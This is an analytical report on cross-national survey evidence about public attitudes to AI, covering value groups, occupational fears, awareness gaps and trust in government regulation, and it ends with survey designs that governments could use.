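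| Secular | Andorra, Canada, Greece, Japan, Singapore, Slovakia, Sweden, Taiwan, Thailand, United States | 61.0% | Highest | +14.3 points |

The last column compares people with others in their own country, after adjusting for ten other sets of values. The figure for the first group is a published log-odds coefficient of −0.179, converted to percentage points.

Across all respondents, optimism about science is the strongest single predictor of a favourable view of AI. The country groups do not follow this pattern: the religious-traditional group is the least optimistic about science but has the most favourable views of AI. The three averages do not suggest a simple inverse relationship either, because the group in the middle on science optimism has the least favourable views.

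The negative slope in the religious-traditional group is based on four countries, and the true slope could be zero or mildly positive. There is stronger evidence that the slope differs between the groups. That result held when Flanders and Nungsari used only the questions that every country had answered, and when they used only the 16 countries where interviews began in 2024. But they describe the analysis as exploratory, and they chose the number of groups after examining the data. The idea that science optimists in Egypt or Bangladesh are no keener on AI than other people in their countries therefore needs a test on new respondents.

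Religion also shows a different pattern across countries than among individuals. In the World Values Survey, the most religious group of countries is the most favourable to AI. But Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms* reports a 2021 survey in which 25% of people in the United States who called religion important in their daily lives expected AI to mostly help people, compared with 43% of those who did not. The country averages could therefore easily mislead a reader into concluding that faith makes people welcome AI.

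Dividing people into types by their values does not help much either. Flanders and Nungsari sorted respondents into 11 profiles, again without using their opinions on AI. The share who called AI good ranged from 49.1% among "religious social traditionalists" to 62.2% among "secular private-choice individualists". However, three other largely religious profiles were above 60%, and the most secular and cosmopolitan profile was 54.1%. Differences between the profiles account for only 0.7% of the variance in opinion.

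### Predicting a country left out of the data

To measure how well their findings transfer, Flanders and Nungsari trained a machine-learning model to predict each person's answer from up to 287 other survey items. They scored the model by its AUC, which is the probability that it rates a random person who called AI good as more likely to have said "good" than a random person who called AI bad. A model that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

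| The model learns from | It predicts | Average score | Range across countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 countries, including people's position relative to compatriots | Other people in the same countries | 0.769 | – |
| All 24 countries, people's own answers only | Other people in the same countries | 0.760 | – |
| One country | Other people in that country | 0.731 | 0.535–0.836 |
| 23 countries | People in the 24th | 0.654 | 0.482–0.747 |

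The drop from 0.769 to 0.654 overstates how much performance falls when a model is applied to a new country. The first model uses each person's position relative to compatriots, which an analyst cannot calculate for a country with no data. The model in the second row lacks this advantage. But its score of 0.760 still appears to come from comparing respondents across all 24 countries together, so it would partly reflect how well the model separates favourable countries from unfavourable ones, as well as how well it separates individuals.

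Comparing the third row with the fourth is fairer, because both are averages of scores within single countries. The drop from 0.731 to 0.654 is a loss of a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The real loss is probably larger, because each national model had only about 1,400 people with an opinion to learn from and test on, and would do better with more data.

The score fell below 0.55, barely better than guessing, in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, the only four countries in the religious-traditional group. If the four failures had fallen at random among the 24 countries, the chance of getting these four would be about one in 10,600.

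The slopes in the first table suggest why. If the slopes are taken at face value, a crude model that uses only science optimism and assumes that optimists like AI would score about 0.70 in the secular countries, 0.60 in the mixed ones and 0.45 in the religious-traditional ones. When the researchers leave out Egypt, 20 of the 23 remaining countries are secular or mixed, so the model trained on them learns mostly from places where that assumption holds.

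Another possible explanation is that answers in some countries are hard to predict even from local data. In at least one country, a model trained on that country's own people scored only 0.535, so the answers there were close to unpredictable. People may have had little basis for an opinion, or may have understood the question in different ways. A country that scores 0.75 with its own data and 0.52 with other countries' data has a distinct pattern of opinion, while one that scores 0.55 and 0.52 may have no pattern to find. Comparing the two scores for each country would separate these cases, which call for different remedies.

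A good AUC does not show that a model can estimate the share of a country's citizens who favour AI. AUC measures only how well the model ranks people, so it would stay the same if the model overestimated everyone's chance of saying "good" by 20 points. The value groups are also a poor guide to national shares, because countries within each group still differ substantially.

Flanders and Nungsari distinguish several ways a finding can transfer. A predictor may point in the same direction everywhere, be equally important everywhere, keep its association once the analyst adds related values, or work through the same mechanism. They fitted ten models in each country, each on a different random split of respondents. Science optimism was among the ten most important predictors in at least one model in all 24 countries, and in at least half of the models in 20 of them. This is good evidence that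 science optimism matters almost everywhere, but weaker evidence about its direction, because an item that strongly lowers approval also ranks as important.

The other items in these top tens are much less reliable. Two models of the same country typically shared only about four of their ten most important predictors, so a ministry using one model to list "what drives opinion on AI in our country" would get a substantially different list from another random split of the data. Science optimism adds less than its first place implies. Without it, the main model's score falls only from 0.769 to 0.747, because other answers carry much of the same information.

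### People who have not heard of AI

The percentages so far leave out everyone who did not choose "good" or "bad". Of the 40,960 respondents, 11.5% said they had not heard of AI, 4.8% said they did not know, and 1% gave no answer. The number of people left out varies enough between groups to change which group comes first.

| Group | Had an opinion, among those who answered or had not heard of AI | "Good", among people with an opinion | "Good", counting those who had not heard of AI |
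|---|---|---|---|
| Religious-traditional | 82.5% | 65.7% | about 54% |
| Mixed | 87.0% | 57.3% | about 50% |
| Secular | 94.2% | 61.0% | about 57% |

The last column multiplies the first two. By this measure the secular group leads, although the survey answers are the same. Neither figure is clearly the right one. People who have not heard of AI do not oppose it, and many might like it once they learned about it. If the same share of them in each group then called AI good, the religious-traditional countries would lead as long as that share was above about 28%. A share that high seems likely, but the survey contains no evidence either way.

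"Not heard of AI" is also an unreliable category. The data contain no such answers from Morocco or Singapore. That could be true of Singapore but is hard to believe of Morocco, and Flanders and Nungsari warn that it may reflect the questionnaire or its translation. In seven countries, at least 10% of people said they did not know, gave no answer or have no recorded answer. Counting "don't know" as having no opinion changes one country's share of people with an opinion by 32.4 percentage points. If interviewers record puzzled respondents as "don't know" in one country and "not heard" in another, the data will show a difference in awareness that does not exist.

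Pew Research Center, by contrast, tells respondents in one sentence that AI is designed to learn human tasks such as recognising speech, asks how much they have heard about it, and then asks everyone, including those who have heard nothing, whether it makes them concerned or excited. Its *Topline questionnaire* (2025) reports both sets of answers, and the bounds from the section on group totals put a range on how many people gave an opinion without having heard of AI.

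| Country | Heard nothing at all about AI | Gave no answer on concern or excitement | Gave an opinion despite having heard nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 49% | 10% | at least 39% |
| Indonesia | 43% | 5% | at least 38% |
| Brazil | 30% | 5% | at least 25% |
| South Africa | 34% | 10% | at least 24% |
| India | 35% | 26% | at least 9% |
| United States | 5% | 1% | at least 4% |

In Kenya, at least 43% of the opinions came from people who had heard nothing about AI before the interview. Their answers may reflect a general attitude to new technology, or a reaction to the interviewer's description. In the United States, almost everyone who gave an opinion had already heard something about AI. Comparing concern in the two countries therefore partly means comparing considered opinions with first reactions.

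Gallup is trying a stricter rule in its 2026 World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries in partnership with Microsoft. Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that interviewers first ask whether people have heard of AI and skip the attitude questions for those who have not. Gallup tested draft questions in interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. An abstract definition of AI confused participants more than it helped, so the final version names common uses and tools familiar in each country. People who knew of AI but did not use it often gave reasoned answers, so Gallup asks them the attitude questions too.

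The same interviews suggest that asking whether AI is good or bad may not capture mixed feelings. Participants resisted choosing between "hopeful" and "worried", and one in India was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Lau and Nugroho report that Gallup replaced the choice with separate yes-or-no questions about each feeling. In the 25 countries that Pew Research Center surveyed, a median of 42% were equally concerned and excited. The World Values Survey has no code for a middle answer, so people with mixed feelings must be recorded as "good", "bad" or "don't know", in proportions that may differ between countries.

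### National income in surveys that reach people offline

Favourability varies with national income in the Ipsos polls, but hardly does in the World Values Survey data. The 14 countries in the religious-traditional and mixed groups average 59.7% favourable, compared with 61.0% in the secular group, which is richer on the whole.

Two older surveys differ more sharply. The World Economic Forum's *Emerging Economies More Optimistic about Artificial Intelligence, Survey Finds* (2022) reported an Ipsos poll of 28 countries from late 2021, in which emerging economies were more positive than high-income ones. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022) found the opposite pattern. For that poll, Gallup asked 125,911 people in 121 countries and territories in 2021 whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. Worldwide, 39% said "mostly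 help" and 28% "mostly harm", but in several of the poorest regions more people expected harm than help. In Eastern Africa, 51% expected harm. In Eastern Asia, which includes rich countries such as Japan and South Korea, 57% expected help and 13% harm.

| Survey | People it can reach | What it asks | Poorer countries compared with richer ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 2021 to 2026 | Members of online panels | Agreement with statements about AI | More positive |
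| Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2021 | People with and without internet access | Help or harm to people in the country | More negative |
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | People with and without internet access | Concern or excitement | Slightly more concerned in richer countries |
| World Values Survey, 2024 onwards | People with and without internet access | Good or bad for humanity | Little difference |

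Online panels may explain the stronger gradient in the Ipsos survey. Only 22% of people in low-income economies had used the internet in the month before the 2021 survey, and Jungherr and colleagues, who used the Ipsos panel, say its quotas are meant to match internet users rather than all adults. All three surveys that reach people offline show a weaker gradient than Ipsos, or a reversed one.

But the three also ask people to choose between opposing views, so yes-saying affects their results less than Ipsos's, which could explain some of the gap. The questions also cover different topics, and someone may be excited about a new phone app and still expect AI to harm the country. The 2021 survey also includes many low-income countries that Ipsos does not poll, and 30% of its respondents had no opinion or did not know.

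Timing may also help explain why the surveys disagree about income. In 2021, before ChatGPT, more people in Northern Africa and Southern Asia expected AI to harm than to help, yet Egypt, Morocco and Bangladesh are now in the most favourable group in the World Values Survey. Opinion there may have improved, or part of the change may come from excluding people who had not heard of AI. The surveys differ in too many ways to attribute the disagreement to any one difference.

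### Fears of AI in six occupations

*Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, by Dong, Conway and colleagues, tests whether one psychological theory can explain differences between countries, rather than searching hundreds of survey items for predictors. The theory is that people fear AI in a job when they think it lacks the human traits the job needs.

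The panel company Toluna recruited 500 people in each country, matched to the population on age and gender. Respondents first rated, from 0 to 100, to what extent a good doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker and journalist should have each of eight traits: warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative. They then watched a one-minute video about AI and rated to what extent AI could have each trait at its full potential. Finally, they rated how afraid they were of AI in each of the six jobs.

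For each person and job, Dong and colleagues counted the traits on which AI's potential equalled or exceeded the requirement. If someone thinks a doctor should score 90 for warmth and 85 for intelligence, and that AI could reach 40 and 95, only intelligence counts as a match. The total number of matches, from 0 to 8, is the only predictor in the main model. Before collecting the data, the researchers registered their prediction that more matches would go with less fear.

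Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, at more than 64 points, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China, at less than 53. India is also among the most enthusiastic countries in the Ipsos polls. People there may like AI products but fear an AI judge, or they may tend to choose high numbers for any question. Comparing jobs within one country avoids the problem of a tendency to choose high numbers, since the same people rate all six jobs. Fear of AI judges ranked first or second in all 20 countries, and fear of AI journalists ranked last or second last in 17.

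To check whether the national differences were real, Dong and colleagues built 20 artificial countries, each from 500 answers drawn at random from the whole survey. Across the six jobs, the variance between country averages was 1.0 to 4.2 for the artificial countries and 13.2 to 37.1 for the real ones, far more than chance would produce. But the artificial countries imply a variance of 1,000 or more among individuals, so nationality probably accounts for only about 1% to 4% of the variation in fear.

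### How much the trait model explains

The prediction held, but the association among individuals was very weak. Each additional matched trait was associated with about 1 point less fear on the 100-point scale, and matches accounted for 0.4% of the variance in fear. The researchers then averaged matches and fear for each job in each country. Across the resulting 120 pairs of averages, matches accounted for 40% of the variance.

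The jump from 0.4% to 40% is partly due to noise. Individual fears have a standard deviation of more than 30 points, which hides an effect of 1 or 2 points. The average for 500 people has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so small differences are much easier to see. If noise were the whole explanation, the slope would be the same at both levels and only the scatter around it would shrink.

The published slopes are −0.06 among individuals and −0.94 among averages. If these are points of fear per percentage point of traits matched, which fits the researchers' own figure of about 1 point per trait, the slope among averages is 16 times as steep. One more matched trait then goes with a fall of less than 1 point in a person's fear but of nearly 12 points in the average fear of a job. Careless ratings would flatten the slope among individuals, but they could explain the whole difference only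 if noise made up about 94% of the variation in people's match counts.

A more plausible reason is that the jobs differ in other ways. People everywhere may fear an AI judge because a judge can send them to prison, and they may also set high requirements for judges. Matches would then predict average fear without causing much of it. Dong and colleagues provide a partial test. When they allowed each occupation its own baseline level of fear, the coefficient among averages fell from −0.94 to −0.42 and the variance explained fell from 40% to 15%. More than half of the variance the model explained at the country level therefore came from differences between jobs that are common to most countries. They also found that the model substantially underestimates fear of AI judges, so something outside the eight traits matters for that job.

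The model has a separate intercept for each country, so the 40% mostly reflects how well it explains the ranking of jobs within each country, not why Americans are more afraid than Japanese people. The finding is best read as evidence that people's expectations of a job help predict whether they fear AI in it, with some variation between countries.

In China, Japan and Turkey, people feared AI more in the jobs where it matched more traits, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Dong and colleagues don't read much into this, since they would expect a few exceptions among 20 countries. A rough calculation supports them. With only six jobs per country, a true correlation of −0.63 in every country (the square root of the 40%) would still produce the wrong sign in about two countries by chance. But the three exceptions are also the three least fearful countries, which is harder to attribute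 to chance. Perhaps the theory describes people who are already worried, and explains little in places where an AI doctor seems unremarkable.

The researchers also found no significant correlation between fear about any of the six jobs and the national characteristics they tested, including GDP, religiosity, the rule of law and individualism. This counts against a strong link between national income and occupational fears but not against a moderate one, because with 20 countries a correlation must exceed about 0.44 in size to be significant, even before correcting for the number of tests.

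Individuals are poor informants about their own country's average fear, so a government could not reliably learn it by asking a few people what their compatriots think. Dong and colleagues also asked respondents how afraid most people in their country were. People mostly gave a figure slightly above their own fear, and between 51% (in China) and 64% (in Nigeria) overestimated the national average. Paying for accurate guesses in South Korea and the United Kingdom made no significant difference.

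The study's design limits how widely its results apply. The researchers chose jobs that were already controversial, so the model has not really been tested on uncontroversial ones. They asked only about fear, which may have raised the level of fear, and they did not control for worries about unemployment, privacy or discrimination. Respondents were again members of an online panel, and the quotas did not cover education or internet use.

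Dong and colleagues also fitted their model to all 20 countries at once, so they did not test whether data from 19 could predict fear in the other. Such predictions would be awkward to use in practice, because an analyst would need ratings of each job and of AI from people in the unsurveyed country, and a survey that collected those ratings could also ask about fear. The model would be more useful for a new job in a country already surveyed. A health ministry that knew what its public expects of midwives and thinks AI can do could make a first guess about fear of AI in midwifery before proposing its use. Because the association among individuals is weak, the guess would apply to average opinion, not to any particular patient.

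## Trust in government regulation and nervousness about AI

One country-level claim about AI attitudes is that people are calmer about AI where they trust the state to regulate it. Governments can use this claim more directly than any of the others. Ipsos (2025) added a question to its 2025 Monitor asking whether people trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Across 30 countries, an average of 54% did, from 31% in the United States to 81% in Singapore. Ipsos plotted these figures against the share of people who said AI products make them nervous, and wrote that the low American score "could certainly account for some of the high levels of nervousness" there. Ipsos (2026) described trust in regulation as one component of the tension between excitement and nervousness, and the United States as an outlier with low trust and high nervousness.

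The relationship between trust and nervousness is much weaker than this suggests. Across the 30 countries, the correlation is 0.04. Without Japan, where both are unusually low, it is −0.15. With 30 countries, a correlation must exceed about 0.36 in size to be distinguishable from zero, and neither does.

| Country | Trust government to regulate AI | Nervous about AI products | Excited about AI products |
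|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 81% | 58% | 67% |
| Indonesia | 76% | 43% | 80% |
| Chile | 67% | 60% | 53% |
| Ireland | 49% | 64% | 41% |
| Japan | 32% | 29% | 46% |
| United States | 31% | 64% | 38% |

The same share of people in Ireland and the United States are nervous about AI, although the share who trust their government to regulate it is 18 points higher in Ireland. An average of 56% are nervous in the eight countries where at least 65% trust their government to regulate AI, and 54% in the six where fewer than 45% do.

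Trust does correlate with excitement (0.71), as Ipsos also noted. Yes-saying, the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, could explain part of this correlation and could also hide a negative one between trust and nervousness.

### A second survey in the same months

In early 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. As expected, countries with more trust tended to have a smaller share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI (r = −0.51). This correlation depends heavily on India, which had the highest trust (89%) and low concern, and Greece, which had the lowest trust (22%) and high concern. Without them it weakens to −0.35, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero with 23 countries.

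The two surveys also differ on which publics trust their regulators. Across the 21 countries in both, the two trust figures correlate at only 0.32. In Germany, 70% trust their country to regulate AI in the Pew survey, and 49% trust their government to do so in the Ipsos survey. In Argentina, the figures are 33% and 61%. People may trust their country's courts and agencies but not the current government, which would explain a gap like Germany's but not one like Argentina's. Differences in samples and answer formats probably also matter.

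### People who trust their regulators, within each country

The claim is about individuals' attitudes, so comparing people in the same country is a better test. In 19 of the 24 countries where Pew did this, people who are mainly excited about AI are more likely than those who are mainly concerned to trust their country to regulate it. The gap ranges from 12 points in Indonesia to 35 points in Greece.

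These figures show what share of concerned people trust their country to regulate AI, but a regulator would want to know what share of the people who trust it are concerned. The published percentages are enough to calculate this. Of every 100 Italians, 50 are mainly concerned, and 27% of those, or 13.5 people, trust Italy to regulate AI. In all, 37 of the 100 trust Italy, so about 36% of those who trust it are mainly concerned. Among the other 63, the share is 58%.

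| Country | Trust their country to regulate AI | Mainly concerned, among those who trust it | Mainly concerned, among everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 22% | 34% | 51% |
| Italy | 37% | 36% | 58% |
| Poland | 53% | 29% | 46% |
| South Korea | 55% | 12% | 21% |
| Australia | 65% | 41% | 63% |
| Germany | 70% | 23% | 43% |
| Indonesia | 74% | 30% | 38% |

In these countries, people who trust their country to regulate AI are less likely to be mainly concerned about it, as the claim requires, but this association is too small to explain most national differences. In Germany, people with this trust are 20 points less likely to be mainly concerned. Trust is 26 points higher in Germany than in the United States. If the 20-point gap applied in both countries, the difference in trust would make concern about 5 points lower in Germany, but the actual difference is 21 points.

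Pew found no significant gap in concern in India, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa or Turkey. India contributes more than any other country to the negative correlation between countries, yet there is no clear sign that Indians who trust the government to regulate AI are less concerned than other Indians. The comparison also can't be made for the United States, which Ipsos used to illustrate the claim, because Pew put the two questions to different American samples.

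The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compared both individuals and countries in a 2025 survey about governments' own use of AI. Respondents rated their confidence that public agencies would achieve six outcomes with AI, such as protecting personal information and keeping humans in charge of critical decisions. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that people with high trust in government tend to be more optimistic, but that optimism is not necessarily higher in high-trust countries.

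The OECD's regression controls for country, so it compares people within the same country. People who expect the government to regulate new technologies appropriately were confident in 0.75 more of the six outcomes, on average, than otherwise similar people. By comparison, men were confident in 0.21 more than women. The model also includes trust in the national government and the civil service, so general trust does not account for all of the 0.75. But the regulation question and the outcome questions are nearly the same, since anyone who thinks the state handles technology well would answer both favourably. The OECD reads the result as support for a "virtuous cycle" between good governance and optimism about AI. A single survey cannot show a cycle, and confidence in public agencies is different from nervousness about AI products.

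### Other reasons why trust and calm might go together

Some people trust most institutions, and may be relaxed about most new technologies for the same reason. A column in The Manila Times (2026) links trust in government to excitement about AI at the country level. It reports that at least half of people in South Korea, India, Nigeria and Sweden trust their government to do what is right, compared with 39% of Americans, and describes those four countries as far more excited about AI than the United States. But only 34% of Swedes told Ipsos in 2025 that AI products excite them, compared with 38% of Americans.

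Pew's questions about foreign regulators give better evidence of a general disposition to trust. In Brazil, 58% of mainly excited people trust the United States to regulate AI, compared with 30% of mainly concerned people. That 28-point gap is almost twice the gap in trust in Brazil itself (48% against 33%). American rules might reassure Brazilians who use American products. But in 15 countries, people who are excited about AI are also more trusting of China as a regulator, and few of them can be relying on Chinese rules for protection. A disposition to trust cannot explain all the results, though. The OECD found that trust in national government is slightly higher among older people, yet 41% of people aged 50 and over had no confidence in any of the six outcomes, against 24% of those under 30.

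In most of the countries Pew surveyed, supporters of the governing party also have more trust in their country to regulate AI than other people do. In March 2025, two months after a Republican president took office, 54% of Republicans and people who lean Republican trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and those who lean Democratic. An election can therefore change who trusts the regulator even if the rules on AI stay the same.

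In some countries people may hesitate to criticise the government to an interviewer or on a panel. This would raise reported trust without changing reported nervousness, so it could produce figures like Singapore's. It is unlikely to happen everywhere. Only 46% of Nigerians told Pew that they trust Nigeria to regulate AI, while 79% trust the United States, and people afraid to criticise their own state would be unlikely to answer that way.

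Nervousness could also influence trust. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous may conclude that no government can handle it. But people can distrust government on AI without being nervous about the technology. In a 2025 survey of all 50 American states cited by Stanford HAI, 41% of people expected federal regulation of AI not to go far enough and 27% expected it to go too far. Both groups might say that they distrust the government on AI, but the second group need not be nervous about AI. Some measures also combine trust with other beliefs. *Public Opinion and the Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), a study of Americans, averages people's trust in governments with their belief that governments have the power to regulate AI. A person can believe that governments have this power without trusting how they will use it.

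Finally, a third factor could produce both trust in government regulation and excitement about AI. Ipsos suggested one such factor, the expectation that AI will improve the national economy. Across its 30 countries, the share of people who expect this correlates at 0.86 with trust and 0.84 with excitement. Holding these expectations constant leaves a correlation of about zero (−0.06) between trust and excitement. Trust might make people more hopeful about the economy, in which case holding expectations constant hides part of its effect. But the country figures are consistent with trust in regulators having no effect of its own.

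### Comparing changes in the same countries

Following countries over time removes many of these rival explanations. Suppose that nervousness in a country in a given year is the sum of four parts:

nervousness = the country's usual level + a shift common to all countries that year + b × trust + everything else.

Subtracting one year from the next gives

change in nervousness = common shift + b × change in trust + change in everything else.

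The country's usual level cancels out, as does every influence that stays the same between the two years, such as history, language, the translation of the question and a stable habit of agreeing with statements. National wealth nearly cancels out because it changes slowly. If trust rises by 10 points in one country and doesn't change in another, and nervousness falls by 2 points in the first and rises by 2 in the second, the estimate of b is −4/10, or −0.4.

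The subtraction does not remove influences that change at different times in different countries. An election, a scandal over an AI system or a new recruitment method for a panel could change trust and nervousness at the same time. The subtraction also does not show whether trust changed nervousness or the reverse.

Ipsos did not ask about trust in government regulation before 2025, so its earlier surveys cannot show how trust changed. The OECD asked a similar question in 2023 and 2025. The share of people expecting their government to regulate new technologies appropriately was stable on average, but rose by 12 points in South Korea and by at least 5 in countries including Australia and the United Kingdom. Over the same two years, nervousness in the Ipsos data fell by 4 points in South Korea, 2 in Australia and 4 in Great Britain, while the average across the 29 countries surveyed in both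 years rose by 1.

This is the most direct support for the claim in any of these surveys, but it is weak. It rests on three countries, each fall is within sampling error, and the OECD changed its wording slightly between the waves. There is also no sign that trust protected countries from growing nervousness, since the change in nervousness between 2023 and 2025 has a correlation of only 0.12 with trust in 2025.

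### The jump of 2023 and the noise since

Average nervousness in the Ipsos surveys was 39% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 50% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. The 2026 edition, Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), reports 52% for people under 35, the most nervous age group, so the overall figure cannot have been higher. Nearly all of the rise came between the first two waves, and Ipsos attributes it to the arrival of ChatGPT.

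Falling trust in regulators could not have caused that jump. If people who distrust their regulator are 20 points more likely to be nervous, a 13-point rise in nervousness would require trust to fall by 65 points. Trust was 54% in 2025, so it would have had to start at 119%. A shock that affects every country in the same year is part of the common shift, which does not explain why one public is more nervous than another.

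The later changes are small enough for sampling error to matter. Ipsos gives a margin of error of 5 points for a sample of 500, the size it used in 18 of the 30 countries, and 3.5 points for a sample of 1,000. A change between two years includes the error of both surveys, so its margin is √2 times as large, or about 7 and 5 points. Between 2024 and 2025, nervousness changed by 3 points or less in 19 of the 30 countries. If sample sizes were the same in both years, it changed by more than the margin of error only in India (+14), Hungary (+11), Chile (+9), Colombia (+8) and Japan (+4, from a sample of 2,000).

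Between 2023 and 2024, the changes in nervousness across the 29 countries had a standard deviation of 3.2 points. Sampling error alone would produce 2.8 to 3.2, so it may account for almost all of the variation. Journalists who wrote about particular countries growing calmer or more anxious that year were probably describing sampling error.

Noise also makes the next year's changes look larger. If one survey's figure happens to be too low, it creates a false fall that year and a false rise the next. Nervousness did tend to rise in 2025 in countries where it had fallen in 2024 (a correlation of −0.42). India's figure was 58% in 2023, 51% in 2024 and 65% in 2025. Stanford HAI calls the 14-point rise in 2025 the sharpest of any country, but the rise since 2023 is 7 points. India's sample is too large for chance to explain swings of this size.

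The list of countries also changes. The 2022 edition covered 28 countries, the 2023 edition 31 and the 2026 edition 32. For 2025, Ipsos reports average nervousness of 53% and Stanford HAI reports 52%, because its figure includes China. That one-point difference is half of that year's rise. Changes in the list cannot explain the 2023 jump, since replacing a fifth of the countries with ones 20 points more nervous would raise the average by only 4 points. But they could easily explain a change of 1 or 2 points, so a trend should use only the countries present in every wave.

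For the United States, a single pollster has a longer series. Pew Research Center (2026) found 52% of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. The 2026 figure is within sampling error of the 50% found in June 2025. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports another Pew survey in which 67% distrusted the government to regulate AI. In March 2025, 47% had expressed little or no trust in the country to do so. The change in wording from "country" to "government" may account for much of the difference. Even if distrust did rise by 20 points, and distrusting people were 20 points more likely to be concerned than trusting people, the predicted rise in concern would be only 4 points. That is too close to the measured 2 points to confirm or refute the claim.

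### What a regulator could rely on

Before a regulator counts on trust to calm the public, surveys with representative samples and comparable wording would have to show that higher trust goes with less nervousness. At present, one major survey shows this association between countries and the other does not. The association would also have to be specific to trust in the regulator, and hold among people with the same party loyalty and general trust in institutions. Most importantly, repeated interviews with the same people, or an experiment, would have to show that people become less nervous after their trust rises.

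Reliably detecting an effect of trust on nervousness would take roughly 420 yearly changes in country averages, or 14 years of a 30-country survey. This assumes that trust typically changes by 4 points a year, that each 10-point gain in trust lowers nervousness by 2 points, and that samples stay at about 500.

Even if the whole gap between trusting and distrusting people in countries like Germany and Italy were causal, a regulator that gained the trust of another tenth of the public would reduce the share who are mainly concerned by about 2 percentage points. Trust may matter more for what people want done about AI. In a survey experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents chose between possible arrangements for regulating AI, and those with more confidence in their national government had a stronger preference for public over private authority. Even people who trusted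 technology companies slightly preferred government authority, so support for a public regulator does not seem to depend on distrust of the industry.

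## Survey designs that could inform AI governance

A government or standards body mostly wants to know what its own public thinks about AI, and it can find out without comparing countries. It needs foreign data mainly when it has no survey of its own or wants to use a finding from abroad. The right survey design depends on the question, and a fairly cheap one is often enough.

### How worried is our public?

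The weakest design that can show what a country's adults think about AI is a single survey of about 1,000 nationally representative adults, with a neutrally worded question. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 American adults for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), using a probability-based online panel, which recruits its members by random sampling instead of letting them sign up. It found that 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade and 17% a positive one. After weighting, the sample is as precise as a simple random sample of about 790 people, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points.

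Probability samples are more accurate than opt-in samples, whose members sign up themselves, but they cost more per interview, as Raynes and Marlar (2026) of Gallup point out. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compares three surveys of each kind with 28 figures from official American statistics, on subjects such as voting and health. The opt-in samples had especially large errors for Hispanic adults and people under 30. No official statistic exists for worry about AI, so nobody can measure a poll's error on that question in the same way.

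A cheaper remedy is to interview a small probability sample and use it to calibrate a large online panel. *Deep Neural Networks for Doubly Robust Estimation with Nonprobability Survey Samples* (2026) describes calibration as weighting the panel until chosen characteristics have the same distribution in both samples. Suppose 60% of panel members used AI last week, but only 30% of a probability sample of 500 people did. On the panel, 30% of users and 60% of non-users are worried. The share who are worried is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 60, or 42%, in the raw panel and 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 60, or 51%, after calibration. The small sample measures AI use only to within 4 points, but an error that large would move the calibrated figure by just 1.2 points.

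Calibration fails if non-users on the panel differ from other non-users. If 70% of all non-users are worried, the true figure is 58%, and the calibrated figure is still 7 points too low. As a check, the survey should therefore ask the small random sample about worry too. *The Accuracy of Measurements with Probability and Nonprobability Survey Samples*, a comparison of American surveys, found that samples combining probability and opt-in respondents were more accurate than opt-in samples but less accurate than probability samples. A government that wants only one national percentage may do best to save the cost of the panel and use its 500 random interviews alone, with a margin of error of about 4.4 points.

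Balanced items add almost nothing to the cost of a survey. The simplest kind makes respondents choose between two opposing views. Another gives opposite statements to two random halves of the sample. Suppose 60% of one half agree that AI will do more harm than good, and 50% of the other half agree that it will do more good than harm. If everyone leaned one way and answered sincerely, the two figures would add up to 100%. The extra 10 points imply that about 10% of people would agree with whichever statement they were shown, and that 56% of the rest expect more harm.

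Anchoring vignettes are useful when a government wants to compare its public with another country's. Respondents rate their own worry from 1 to 7, then use the same scale to rate the worry of a fictional person, such as Maria, who avoids online banking because she fears AI fraud. Suppose that people in country A give themselves 4 on average and Maria 4, while people in country B give themselves 5 and Maria 6. The raw scores make B look more worried, but people in A rate themselves as worried as Maria, while people in B rate themselves less worried than her. The method assumes that people judge Maria by the standard they apply to themselves, and that her story conveys the same degree of worry in every language. It also lengthens the interview, and a survey of a single country needs it less.

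The question should also name a use of AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that people tend to support AI that helps human experts, as in medical diagnosis, and to be more sceptical of AI that replaces judgement or threatens civil liberties. Yet 39% of the studies covered AI in general. A ministry that regulates hiring software learns little from worry about "AI", because one respondent may be thinking of chatbots and another of weapons. Asking everyone about three uses takes more interview time, while assigning each person one of the three at random leaves only a third of the sample for each use.

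### Who is worried, and why?

A single national survey can also show who is worried, provided that the organisation publishes individual answers or detailed breakdowns. An organisation that surveys several countries should report the breakdown for each one, along with the within-country and between-country slopes. Pew Research Center reported breakdowns by country for trust in the United States as a regulator of AI. In Australia, 53% of people on the ideological right trusted it, compared with 15% of those on the left. In Spain, the figures were 45% and 21%. Publishing individual data costs much less than collecting them, but the organisation has to remove identifying details and document its weights.

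Finding out why people are worried requires a more demanding design, such as repeated interviews with the same people. These can show whether those who begin using AI at work become less worried. Comparing people's answers over time removes the effect of their stable traits, as it does for a country's average, but other events in their lives could still explain the change.

Interviewing the same people repeatedly also measures change more precisely. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked its main AI questions in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, with about 1,300 people each time. If the same people answered both times and their answers correlated at 0.7, a change of about 3 points would be distinguishable from sampling error. With two separate samples, the change would have to be about 5 points.

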